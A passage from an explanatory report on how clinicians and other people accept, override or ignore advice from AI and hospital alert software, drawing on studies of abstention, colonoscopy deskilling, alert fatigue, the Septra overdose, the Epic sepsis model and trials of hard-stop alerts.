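The advised person's final answer in this example matches 80% of the right advice and 44% of the wrong advice, close to the rates assumed for the nurses. In most of these matches, the person had already reached the same answer without the advice. A low override rate may therefore show that people and software often reach the same answers, and be little evidence of whether people would catch an error.

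Both totals are below the 800 that the AI would get right alone. In the actual datasets, the tree narrowed the gap where advised people did worse than the AI alone, and it outperformed them where they did better than the AI.

The tree caught fewer of the AI's errors than advised people did, which matters more for safety than average accuracy does. It was right 11.9 percentage points less often than advised people when the AI was wrong, and 10.4 points more often when the AI was right. Because the AI was right in 77% of cases, in every 100 cases the tree gains about eight correct answers where the AI was right and loses just under three where it was wrong. The tree would be the worse choice if accepting an AI error did more than about three times as much harm as rejecting a right answer.

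It also takes more work, because each disagreement between the first person and the AI needs a second person, and they disagreed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Some of the gain may come from that second opinion, since the people who received advice had no colleague to consult. People were barely better than chance at spotting fake hotel reviews, so tiebreakers helped little on that task, and the tree did worse than some forms of advice with explanations.

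Under this procedure, the first person can no longer reject the AI's answer on their own, because a tiebreaker may side with the AI. But every disagreement produces two separate judgments and a decision between them, which is a much better record of an override than a click on "dismiss".

### Withholding some of the advice

A developer can also make the software abstain, or give no advice, in some cases. The usual purpose is to withhold advice that is likely to be wrong, but abstaining may also affect how people treat the advice the software does give. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues tested this second effect in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (October 2026).

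The 455 participants made eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card or planning for retirement. They gave a first answer, saw the AI's response and could then change it. One group got advice every time. For the other group, the AI withheld advice on two of the four decisions from the third to the sixth and displayed "No advice available." The researchers compared how often each group switched to the AI's recommendation in the last two decisions, where everyone got advice.

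Among the roughly 25% of participants who rated their own financial skills highest, abstention raised acceptance of the advice from 38.2% to 53.3%. Among the others, acceptance fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Participants' ratings of their own skill predicted how they responded to abstention, but their accuracy before seeing the advice did not.

The effect did not come from better advice, because the software chose at random when to abstain and all the advice it gave was sound. Abstention seems to have prevented a decline in how often people accepted advice. Among self-rated experts who had started with a wrong answer, acceptance fell from 57% early on to 41% later for those who always got advice, but rose slightly, from 61% to 67%, for those whose adviser sometimes abstained. These figures come from small groups, and the decline by itself was not quite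 statistically significant.

This resembles alert fatigue, although nobody had received bad advice and the session lasted only about 15 minutes. Some of the constant advice was not very useful, though, because each question had two equally good answers and the AI sometimes recommended one to a person who had already chosen the other. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the decline to the effort of weighing each recommendation. Self-rated experts whose adviser abstained did report less mental effort, but the researchers estimate that this reduction accounts for only about 2.3 points of the rise in acceptance.

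The experiment measured *h* but not *f*, because it included no wrong advice. If abstention merely makes confident people more willing to accept any advice, they would accept more wrong advice too. A developer who withholds the least reliable advice would also raise *p*, which would make it safer for users to accept more advice but leave them without help in the hardest cases.

### Whether the skill survives regular use

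Telling right advice from wrong takes knowledge of the subject, which people can lose if they stop practising. Suppose regular use of the dosing program lowers nurses' own accuracy, so that *a* falls from 0.7 to 0.6 and *b* from 0.6 to 0.5. With the weaker program, advisory accuracy drops from 74.8% to 71.9%, even though the advice is as easy to ignore as before.

The best-known evidence for such a loss, called deskilling, comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. AI software marks possible polyps on the screen, and the doctor decides what to do about them. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced this software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others.

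The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

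This was an observational study that did not randomly assign doctors to start using AI or continue without it, so anything else that changed between the two periods could have contributed to the fall. One large change was that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The centres with the highest initial rates had the biggest falls, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by luck.

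Detection with the AI switched on was 25.3%, also below the rate before the software arrived. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, though this difference in detection was not statistically significant after adjustment. The drop without AI, however, remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per examination hardly changed.

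In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautioned against concluding that AI alone had caused the drop. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, also lists seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients as possible explanations.

Other doctors accepted the finding but disputed what it meant. In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that "skill reallocation" describes it better than "deskilling". If software reliably finds polyps, doctors may put less effort into spotting them and more into examining hidden parts of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the software is absent or misleading. They recommended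 regular practice with the AI off, and separate checks of how doctors perform with and without it.

In another letter in the same issue, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov worried more about trainees, who might learn to look for the software's marks instead of polyps. They cited an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes moved over less of the image when AI was on. A doctor who waits for marks is less likely to find a polyp that the software misses. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that rigorous trials should come next.

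A prospective trial in Norway has since found no lasting loss in polyp detection. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. Neither group's rate after AI was removed differed significantly from its rate before AI.

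The trials conflict less than they seem to. The Norwegian researchers tested doctors after taking the AI away, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that deskilling may fade once the software is gone. Their trial also doesn't rule out a modest loss among experienced doctors, since its confidence interval includes a fall of up to 24% in the odds of finding a polyp.

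Even if the loss fades after the software is removed, it would still affect hospitals that keep using the software. It is also unclear how much these hospitals would benefit from practice with the AI off. The Polish doctors did 47% of their later examinations without AI, far more than most hospitals would schedule as practice, and their detection rate on those examinations still fell.

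## Hospital alerts that are routinely overridden

Hospitals have used advisory software for decades, and their computers log how often staff disregard it. These staff are professionals dealing with real patients, unlike the participants in most of the experiments. But the logs rarely show whether staff were right to disregard an alert.

### How alerts fire and doctors dismiss them

When a doctor orders a drug, the hospital's software compares the order with the patient's record. If it finds a problem, such as an allergy, an interaction with another drug or an unusually high dose, it shows a warning. Most warnings are soft alerts, which the doctor can dismiss. A hard stop blocks the order until the doctor changes it or someone else approves it.

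*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) studied allergy alerts at a large teaching hospital in Birmingham, Alabama. If a doctor there orders codeine for a patient with a recorded allergy to morphine, the software pauses the order because the two drugs are in the same class. The doctor can accept the warning, or override it and pick a reason from a list. In 2023, doctors and other prescribers overrode 98.9% of 101,492 such alerts.

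Most of the alerts had little relevance. The drug exactly matched the recorded allergy in only 9.7% of them. In 70%, the patient had already received the drug that set off the alert, and in 52% had received it after staff recorded the allergy. A doctor who sees that a patient took codeine last month without trouble has a good reason to dismiss a codeine warning based on a recorded morphine allergy.

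The number of alerts can also be overwhelming. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.4 million alerts at two Saudi hospitals, all of them soft. Doctors overrode 95.2%. For inpatients, the software produced more than three alerts for every drug ordered. About 80% of all the alerts warned of a duplicate drug, and sometimes the "duplicate" was part of a single dose. For example, a doctor who made up nine milligrams of warfarin from tablets of different strengths could set off several duplicate alerts.

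Dismissing alerts then becomes a habit. For *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia. Many had read the alerts carefully at first but later recognised them by a title or a colour, or knew which one was coming before it appeared. One compared dealing with them to whack-a-mole. Some doctors started reading alerts again after making a mistake, but the habit tended to return. Doctors also dismissed alerts that came at a bad time, such as a reminder to update a patient's resuscitation plan that appeared while they were opening the record for something else.

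Newton and colleagues also heard that an alert could be useful even if the doctor quickly dismissed it, because it prompted a moment's thought. So an override doesn't prove that the advice had no effect. But the Alabama figures suggest that a lot of overriding is automatic. Prescribers there overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of alerts about milder ones. If they had weighed each alert, the gap would probably be larger, unless nearly all the patients with dangerous allergies on record had in fact tolerated the drug.

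### Whether doctors were right to override

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of drug alerts published between 2000 and early 2019. Average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%. The share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100% and depended heavily on the type of alert.

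| Type of alert | Share of alerts overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63.4–100% |
| Drug interaction | 56.3–95.6% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–96.8% | 43.9–88.8% |
| Prescribing for older patients | 2.1–87.1% | 14.3–57% |
| Kidney function | 74.4–97.1% | 27–87.5% |

Similar override rates can come with very different results, as in the two hospital wards described earlier. In one of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, Wong and colleagues looked at intensive care units where staff overrode about 97% of both dose alerts and kidney alerts. Reviewers judged 87.5% of the kidney overrides appropriate, but only 43.9% of the dose overrides. For every 1,000 alerts of each kind, staff inappropriately overrode about 120 kidney alerts and 540 dose alerts.

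"Appropriate" is a weaker standard than it may seem. The reviewers, mostly pharmacists and doctors, checked each override against guidelines and the patient's record. They often accepted "will monitor" as a reason, although the doctor may later forget to monitor. Their close agreement with one another shows only that they applied the criteria consistently. Five of the 23 studies also looked at harm, and all five reported more adverse drug effects after inappropriate overrides.

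Even a small share of inappropriate overrides adds up when there are millions of alerts. Reviewers at the Saudi hospitals judged that doctors were right to override 32 of 37 duplicate-drug alerts. If that share held for all 3.4 million overrides of that type, about 450,000 were inappropriate. The same reviewers approved only 23 of 37 overrides of drug-allergy alerts, which would make about 4,200 of the 11,122 inappropriate. Samples of 37 are too small for precise estimates. The 4,200 allergy overrides probably matter more than the duplicate-drug ones, because an allergic reaction can kill and many duplicate prescriptions are harmless.

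### Eleven alerts at the Mayo Clinic

A hospital that counts overrides can at least see where they are concentrated. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) examined about 1,500 different alerts that interrupted staff at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, between January and June 2023. They excluded warnings about drug interactions and drug allergies. Eleven of the alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides.

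Eight of the 11 alerts had steady override rates throughout the six months. Together they appeared about 1.1 million times, and staff took no action 95% of the time. The most frequent alert notified doctors that nobody had verified the medicines a patient was taking before admission. It appeared 303,166 times, and staff took no action 299,523 times, or about 1,650 times a day.

A panel of more than 30 doctors, nurses, pharmacists and technical staff discussed why people ignored these alerts. They traced the overrides of the medication alert to a design fault. Pharmacists and doctors share the job of checking a new patient's medicines, and the alert appeared if a doctor opened the list before the pharmacist had finished, when the doctor could do nothing useful about it. Another alert, which staff overrode 98% of the time, asked nurses to arrange a suicide assessment. It relied on old diagnoses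 such as depression in the patient's general list of problems, not on the reason for the current admission, and it had no button for taking the recommended action.

An alert about unverified allergies had a workflow problem similar to the medication alert's. It interrupted doctors who opened the allergy section before a nurse or pharmacist had completed their part. The panel found another design fault in an alert that the emergency department was not on a patient's treatment team, which appeared by accident when outpatient staff opened the patient's record. The other four of the eight alerts were meant to meet regulations or accreditation rules, such as those on discharge planning. One reminded nurses to complete the paperwork for a blood transfusion, although some requirements could not be completed during the patient's stay. Al Wahsh and colleagues estimate that around half of all interruptions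 concerned regulation and compliance.

The case that being easy to ignore helped these alerts survive is strongest for the medication alert. A hard stop would have blocked doctors about 1,650 times a day, and the hospitals would almost certainly have fixed or removed it within a week, though some patients would have waited longer for treatment in the meantime. Because doctors could dismiss the alert with one click, work went on and the fault remained. This is an inference, because nobody tried the hard stop.

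The explanation fits the four compliance alerts less well. The hospitals kept them because of outside rules, which would have applied even if staff had complained loudly. Ignorability may still have played a part, since it let the hospitals satisfy a rule by displaying an alert that barely changed patients' care.

The record system had been counting the overrides all along, and Al Wahsh and colleagues found the 11 alerts with reporting tools the hospitals already had. Whoever proposed a new alert had to report on it within three months of its introduction, but after that, nobody was clearly responsible for checking it.

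The remaining three alerts had rising override rates or volumes, and the team investigated one in detail. It warned staff that a patient was not under the right isolation precautions for an infection. In April 2023 its overrides rose sharply, mostly at one site, and it came to account for almost 10% of all overrides. The expert panel had never heard of it. Technical staff found no error in its logic, but interviews explained the rise. The hospitals had just stopped requiring everyone to wear masks against COVID-19, which changed the precautions that patients needed. The alert was also originally designed for infection-control administrators, and someone had later modified it to interrupt nurses, who did not think the task was theirs.

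Al Wahsh and colleagues recommended showing it silently to the administrators alone. They do not report override rates after the change. Their investigation shows that a hospital can use a count of overrides to decide where to look, but it could not have learned what was wrong from the count alone.

### The Septra overdose

In 2013 a 16-year-old boy with a rare genetic disease was in a children's hospital at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) for a routine colonoscopy. He was supposed to take one pill of Septra, a common antibiotic, but he took 38½.

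In *Wachter's Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT*, Salber describes how the error began. A pharmacist asked the doctor to change an earlier order to 160 milligrams, the amount in one pill. The doctor typed 160, but the ordering screen had kept the earlier order's unit, milligrams per kilogram of body weight, so the software multiplied 160 by the boy's weight.

The software warned of an overdose, but the doctor and the pharmacist each dismissed the alert they received. Robert Wachter, a senior UCSF doctor who wrote a book about the case, thinks this looks careless only to people who don't know how many alerts there were. In *What Are the Dangers of Alert Fatigue?*, he puts the monthly number at UCSF at 30,000 for doctors and 160,000 for pharmacists. According to PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a guide from the US government's patient-safety website, colleagues had told the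 doctor to "just ignore the alerts".

A robot then filled the order, so no pharmacist counted out the pills. According to GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016), the nurse thought the dose looked high and considered asking the head nurse, who was busy, but instead scanned the barcode on the first pill. The computer reassured the nurse by confirming the number, although that number was the one in the mistaken order. The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016) reports that the boy later complained of tingling so strong that he felt "numb all over". He then had a seizure and stopped breathing, but he recovered.

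The doctor and the pharmacist each wrongly overrode an alert, while the nurse's error looks more like automation bias. All three were free to stop the overdose. The nurse had doubts but no quick way to settle them. Whether automatic action would have been safer depends on what was automated. A machine that carried out the order would have given the same overdose, but software that automatically refused any dose dozens of times too high would have prevented the harm.

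UCSF investigated and found many causes. KevinMD's *The downsides of automating health care* (2015) lists an overly complex ordering program, a busy pharmacy where staff were easily distracted, a nurse working on an unfamiliar floor, alert fatigue, and a culture that may have discouraged people from questioning the computer. UCSF also let Wachter interview the staff involved and publish an account that other hospitals could learn from. In April 2015 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, urged them to treat information technology as a safety issue, though PSNet does not attribute that recommendation to the overdose.

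Wachter wants hospitals to review their alerts one by one and remove any that people always dismiss. He argues that each dismissed alert makes people less likely to read the next one. This approach is sensible for the Mayo Clinic's medication alert. But the intensive care staff in Wong and colleagues' study overrode 97% of dose alerts, and more than half of those overrides were inappropriate. Hospitals need to know whether an alert was right before they remove it, because relying on override rates alone could easily lead them to remove the kind of warning that would have protected the boy.

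### The Epic sepsis model

The Septra alerts were correct, but people ignored them. The opposite problem arose with a model from Epic, which makes electronic record systems for hospitals. The model estimated a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, so that staff could start treatment early.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), researchers at the University of Michigan compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). It flagged 6,971 stays, only 12% of which involved sepsis, so a doctor who looked into every alert would have found about seven patients without sepsis for each one who had it.

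The model had seemed accurate in the company's own tests. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute attributes this to one of the model's inputs, which was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Doctors prescribe antibiotics when they suspect sepsis, so the model could appear to predict cases that a doctor had already recognised, without helping doctors who had not yet noticed the illness.

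Ignorability gave some protection against false alarms, since doctors could decide not to treat a patient who was obviously well. But it could not protect patients whom the model missed, and override records don't include those cases. If doctors had explained every dismissal, Epic might have learned that the model raised too many false alarms, but not that it failed to flag two thirds of sepsis cases. The Michigan researchers found the missed cases by starting with the patients who had sepsis and then checking what the model had predicted.

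Epic revised the model in 2022. STAT, a health news site, reported that the new version relied less on antibiotic orders and used a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, and that Epic now advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. These changes came after outsiders published their results, which suggests that the pressure from doctors routinely ignoring poor alerts was not enough on its own. This is uncertain, because Epic's customers may also have complained in private.

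### Workarounds and override comments

Hospital staff worked around faults long before they had pop-up alerts. In *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, Tucker and Edmondson (2003) studied how nurses in nine hospitals dealt with everyday problems such as missing supplies. The nurses usually did only what was needed to continue caring for the patient, which Tucker and Edmondson call first-order problem solving. Second-order problem solving also deals with the cause, for instance by telling the person responsible.

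If a ward runs out of clean sheets, a nurse can borrow some from the ward next door. The patient gets a clean bed, but the laundry staff don't find out that they deliver too few sheets, so the same thing happens next week. Tucker and Edmondson blame time pressure and the expectation that good nurses solve problems on their own. Managers learn less about these problems when nurses are better at coping with them.

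Overriding an alert is an even easier workaround than borrowing sheets, and the hidden-cost claim predicts the same result. The Mayo Clinic's alerts largely fit this prediction. An important difference is that the computer records every override, whereas nobody counts borrowed sheets. Some systems also let staff type comments, which can reveal faults.

*Why do users override alerts?* (Liu, McCoy and colleagues, 2024) describes an alert that suggested insulin for emergency room patients. Doctors often overrode it with comments such as "patient is already on insulin". Researchers investigated and found that the alert's logic overlooked some of the insulin that patients had already received. Each doctor had only explained why one alert was wrong for one patient, but together the comments pointed to a fault in the software.

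Other researchers trained a simple statistical program to pick out the comments most worth reading, and used those comments to find malfunctions in 26% of the alert rules they examined. The program was only moderately accurate, scoring 0.738 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. People also had to label many comments by hand to train it.

Liu and colleagues used the language model GPT-4 to summarize override comments instead. Staff at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee had written 85,886 of these comments in a year, far more than its experts could easily read. The researchers picked eight alerts and gave GPT-4 up to 500 comments about each. Two doctors separately summarized the same comments. Five specialists rated all the summaries from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had written them.

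GPT-4's summaries scored higher than the doctors' for completeness (3.4 against 2.7) and about the same for usefulness (4.0 against 3.9). The specialists found no invented content. One alert recommended naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, and GPT-4 listed an existing prescription among the reasons for overriding it. A hospital could act on that by having the alert check for one. But the experiment tested only the quality of the summaries, not whether anyone used them to improve an alert. Language models have improved greatly since GPT-4, so summarising is unlikely to be what stops hospitals from improving their alerts.

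A bigger problem is that doctors often give no reason for an override, and a language model can't recover one from a blank or meaningless comment. Liu and colleagues chose alerts with at least 20 comments and discarded any comment that was blank, a single character or something like "n/a". Such a filter would have left little at the Saudi hospitals, where doctors typed a comment for only 13,461 of 4.2 million overrides, and 68% of those comments were meaningless, such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

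The drop-down menus were hardly more informative. In 37.7% of the Saudi overrides, doctors chose "no overridden reason selected", and in another 43.3% they chose "physician approved override", which also gives no reason. In Alabama the most common choice was "Interaction noted, will take precautions", but doctors told Masud and colleagues informally that they often expected the alert and picked any reason, such as the default. One of the Australian doctors said that nobody had explained how to answer, "so you just choose something that makes sense."

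Alert fatigue therefore damages the record of why doctors override alerts, as well as their response to the alerts. A doctor who has stopped reading warnings will probably not write a thoughtful explanation for dismissing them. The systems with the most irrelevant alerts are most in need of fixing, but they may produce the least useful comments. Requiring doctors to explain every override would probably yield more comments like "CCCC", and it would also slow down good overrides.

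Hospitals can look for errors directly, which takes more work than counting clicks but can identify dangerous overrides even when the doctor has given no reason. Researchers described by PSNet used an automated search to detect antibiotic overdoses, many of which had reached patients and caused symptoms. They used the results to refine the alerts and remove some useless ones.

Someone still has to act on the findings. Vanderbilt's Clickbusters programme, in which staff and specialists put alerts through a ten-step review, cut unnecessary alerts by 15%. The gain is worthwhile, but the reviews take a lot of work. Hospitals can make many such changes themselves, since they often write or adjust their own alert rules. In the Saudi hospitals, for example, pharmacists had tailored seven of the 11 types of alert.

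The software company may have to fix other faults, such as the way an ordering screen handles units, and it has less reason to hurry. Wachter points out in PSNet's *New Insights Safety and Health IT* that if a doctor ignores a crucial alert after dozens of useless ones, people may not classify the resulting injury as harm caused by technology. Even a hospital that does blame the software can't easily switch to another system. Wachter says a person can change search engines in seconds if another is 5% or 10% better, but an alternative to a hospital's record system would have to be "4000% better" to justify the switch.

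## Trials of hospital alerts that are easier or harder to dismiss

Hospital logs show how often doctors dismiss alerts, but not whether patients would be better off if alerts were harder to dismiss. Several research teams have tested this by giving some clinicians an ordinary warning and others one that is harder to dismiss.

*Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a large academic health system where interruptive alerts appeared 53,106 times a month and took up about 71 hours of staff time, or roughly five seconds each. If every alert took 30 seconds instead, the total would rise to more than 440 hours a month, so making alerts harder to dismiss is worth the added time only if it improves decisions.

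### A nearly hard stop for two drugs

In 2006 Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania began testing a stronger alert for one dangerous pair of drugs, warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Warfarin prevents blood clots. Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole is the antibiotic sold as Septra, the drug in the San Francisco overdose. Patients who take both are more likely to bleed, because the antibiotic inhibits an enzyme that helps break down warfarin and may disrupt the gut bacteria that make vitamin K, which blood needs to clot. *Warfarin and Antibiotics* describes a study of older people on warfarin in which a recent prescription for this antibiotic was associated with nearly four times the odds of hospitalization for bleeding in the upper gut.

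Some patients need both drugs anyway. According to *Shared Decision-Making for Drug-Drug Interactions*, warfarin is the only anticoagulant indicated for people with mechanical heart valves. Without it, a clot can form on the valve. The antibiotic is the best treatment for some serious infections, and doctors use it against Pneumocystis pneumonia, which mainly affects people with weak immune systems. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, reported that about 300 of its patients a year received the two drugs together, sometimes with good reason, as with some HIV patients.

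The trial covered 1,981 clinicians, nearly all of them resident doctors. For half of them, the software refused any order that would combine the drugs. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, clinicians could get past this "nearly hard stop" by recording that the patient needed the antibiotic because of Pneumocystis, or by phoning the pharmacist. Doctors therefore often had to call to get the drug. The other half worked under the hospitals' usual arrangement, in which a pharmacist phoned the prescriber to recommend against the combination.

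The researchers counted a "desired response" whenever the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 57.2% of the hard-stop alerts (111 of 194) and 13.5% of the control group's alerts (20 of 148).

After six months, the university's ethics board ended the trial because four patients had not received a drug they needed on time. Two needed the antibiotic and two needed warfarin. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports delays of up to three days. Penn Medicine says none of the four was harmed. But David Bates, a doctor who wrote an editorial about the trial, thought the patients who needed the antibiotic were at greater risk from going without it than they would have been from its interaction with warfarin.

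Strom thought clinicians probably got distracted partway through and never phoned the pharmacist. A doctor who gets distracted after clicking past a soft alert has usually already ordered the drug, but one who gets distracted after a hard stop leaves the patient without it. The hard stop therefore worked much like a system deployed to make decisions, since it blocked the order unless somebody intervened.

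The trial's main measure probably counted these four delays as successes, because a doctor who forgot to make the call also did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. At the control group's rate, about 26 of the 194 alerts would have counted as successes, so the hard stop prevented roughly 85 more orders. If four of those orders were for drugs that patients urgently needed, the alert did more good than harm unless a delay was over 20 times as harmful as an unnecessary combination. A delay could well be that harmful, because untreated pneumonia can kill and many patients can take both drugs without bleeding.

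That calculation is rough. The researchers identified four delays but may have missed others, and a pharmacist's phone call may have changed some orders in the control group after the ten minutes.

The delays might have gone unnoticed outside a trial, because a hospital that installed the alert would have seen prescribing improve fourfold and had little reason to look further. The ethics board at first objected to the study because it thought the hard stop would obviously work, so it would be unethical to leave the control group with the usual phone calls. It let the trial proceed on condition that somebody monitored patients for harm.

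Strom concluded that hospitals should use such alerts very sparingly, where there is no alternative. International Business Times gives the example of an order for isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, for a pregnant patient. A hard stop there would block few legitimate orders. The warfarin alert concerned one of the few drug interactions that research has shown to matter, but it still blocked treatment that some patients needed.

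### Asking for a reason

The same researchers tested a milder obstacle at around the same time. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) concerned the combination of warfarin and NSAIDs, which are painkillers such as ibuprofen. Taking both nearly doubles the risk of bleeding in the gut compared with taking warfarin alone. One group of clinicians saw a commercial alert that required no response. The other had to respond before going on. According to the trial's registration entry, as copied in Veeva's *Warfarin and non steroidal anti inflammatory drugs NSAID customized alert*, they had to pause and enter a "reason for override".

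The extra step did not help. Among the 1,963 clinicians, those who had to respond gave up the order after 25% of alerts (114 of 464), compared with 28% (154 of 560) for those with the passive alert. The adjusted odds of inappropriate ordering were 1.22 times as high with the new alert (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 2.16). This interval is compatible with clinicians giving up the order after anywhere from about 15% to 35% of the new alerts. The trial therefore doesn't rule out a modest benefit, but it makes an effect as large as the nearly hard stop's very unlikely.

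The two trials suggest that a few seconds of extra work may change very little, but they can't reliably show how much effort is enough because they involved different drugs and control groups. A doctor can enter a reason without reconsidering the order, much as the Saudi doctors typed "CCCC", but a phone call takes longer and brings in somebody who may object.

A small task can help if it makes people look at the detail they might have got wrong. Columbia University's *Our Impact* describes a trial in which Adelman and colleagues tested two ways to stop doctors from entering orders for the wrong patient. One group had to confirm the patient's name, gender and age with a single click. Another had to type in the patient's initials, gender and age before the order screen opened. A third did neither. The researchers estimated errors by counting orders that a clinician quickly withdrew and then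 entered for another patient. Both tasks significantly reduced these errors.

*Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) puts the reduction in that trial at 41%, and reports a 35% reduction when an emergency department introduced the typing task for eight weeks. Wrong-patient orders are an easier problem than the warfarin one, because a doctor who has opened the wrong record can see the mistake by reading the name and almost never has a good reason to continue. A doctor who prescribes warfarin with a painkiller may already know about the risk and have decided to accept it.

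The strongest evidence for requiring reasons comes from Roshanov, Fernandes and colleagues (2013). *Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems* compared systems that advise clinicians across 162 randomised trials. A system counted as effective if it significantly improved the trial's main measure of care or of patients' health, or at least half of the measures if there was no single main one. Of the systems, 58% were effective. Systems that required a reason for overriding advice had 11.23 times the odds of being effective.

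This figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.98 to 63.72. The original researchers randomly assigned clinicians or patients to have the software or not, but they did not randomly assign the requirement to give a reason. Developers may have required reasons mainly for advice that was accurate and important, which doctors would have been more likely to follow anyway. Roshanov and colleagues call the analysis observational and recommend trials that compare the same system with and without the feature. The second warfarin trial was close to such a test and found no benefit, but it appeared in the summer of 2010, too late for their search for trials, which had ended in January.

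They also warn that requiring a reason is dangerous if doctors accept a recommendation just to avoid explaining themselves. Doctors could then follow more wrong advice as well as more right advice, as in Beck and colleagues' greenhouse-gas experiment.

*Computerized decision support for antimicrobial prescribing*, a 2025 review, still relies on Roshanov and colleagues' result in advising that successful systems tend to require a justification. It also reports that across 122 studies, decision support increased the share of patients receiving the desired care by only 5.8%.

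The reasons doctors give for overriding an alert can be informative when the choices offered fit what they actually do. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) examined an alert that recommended blood pressure treatment for people with chronic kidney disease. Doctors overrode more than half of the alerts, most often choosing "will repeat the blood pressure measurement", "will review chart" or "will discuss with patient". These are sensible reasons to wait, and they suggest that the doctors had read the advice. But when doctors accepted the order that the alert had already ticked, they went on to sign it only about a third of the time, so a log of clicks on the alert would have greatly overstated how often they followed its advice.

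### Kidney alerts that nobody had to follow

A large trial at Yale raised the possibility that an alert can lead to patient deaths, not just waste a doctor's time, even if the doctor can close it in five seconds.

Acute kidney injury is a sudden fall in the kidneys' ability to filter blood. It affects about 15% of hospital patients, and fewer than half of those affected have it noted in their records. Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, randomly assigned 6,030 such patients at six hospitals to an alert or to usual care. The alert appeared whenever a clinician who could give orders opened the patient's record. It included an option to add the condition to the patient's list of problems and a link to a menu of tests, but it recommended no treatment. If a clinician agreed or disagreed that the patient had a kidney injury, that clinician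 did not see the alert again for 48 hours. There were about 38 alerts per patient, including the hidden alerts that the software logged for the usual-care group.

The alerts made no difference overall. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients in the alert group and 20.9% in the usual-care group had died, needed dialysis or developed a more severe kidney injury. But at the two non-teaching hospitals, 59 of 379 patients with alerts died (15.6%), compared with 33 of 386 without them (8.6%).

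Wilson and colleagues could not explain how the alerts might have caused deaths. Clinicians had noticed the alerts, since patients in the alert group were slightly more likely to get urine tests (17.0% against 14.9%) and intravenous fluids (38.4% against 34.8%). Too much fluid can be dangerous, but differences in fluids did not account for the deaths. Neither did medicines, kidney consultations, the type of clinician who saw the alert or the number of other alerts clinicians received.

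The researchers could suggest only more general explanations. The alert might have distracted staff from more important care, or teaching hospitals might have had safeguards that smaller hospitals lacked. Clinicians might also have felt compelled to do something unnecessary, perhaps because they feared legal trouble if they did nothing. In that case, the penalty they expected would have made the alert hard to ignore, even though it was easy to close.

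There are some reasons to take the deaths seriously. If the two hospitals had been the whole trial, a gap this large would be unlikely by chance (P = 0.003), and adjusting for differences between the patients reduced the relative risk only from 1.82 to 1.58. Two years before the trial, 8.6% of comparable patients at these hospitals had died, the same as in the usual-care group, so that group's death rate was not unusually low. The team had also added a test for differences between hospitals to its plan before the alerts started at these two.

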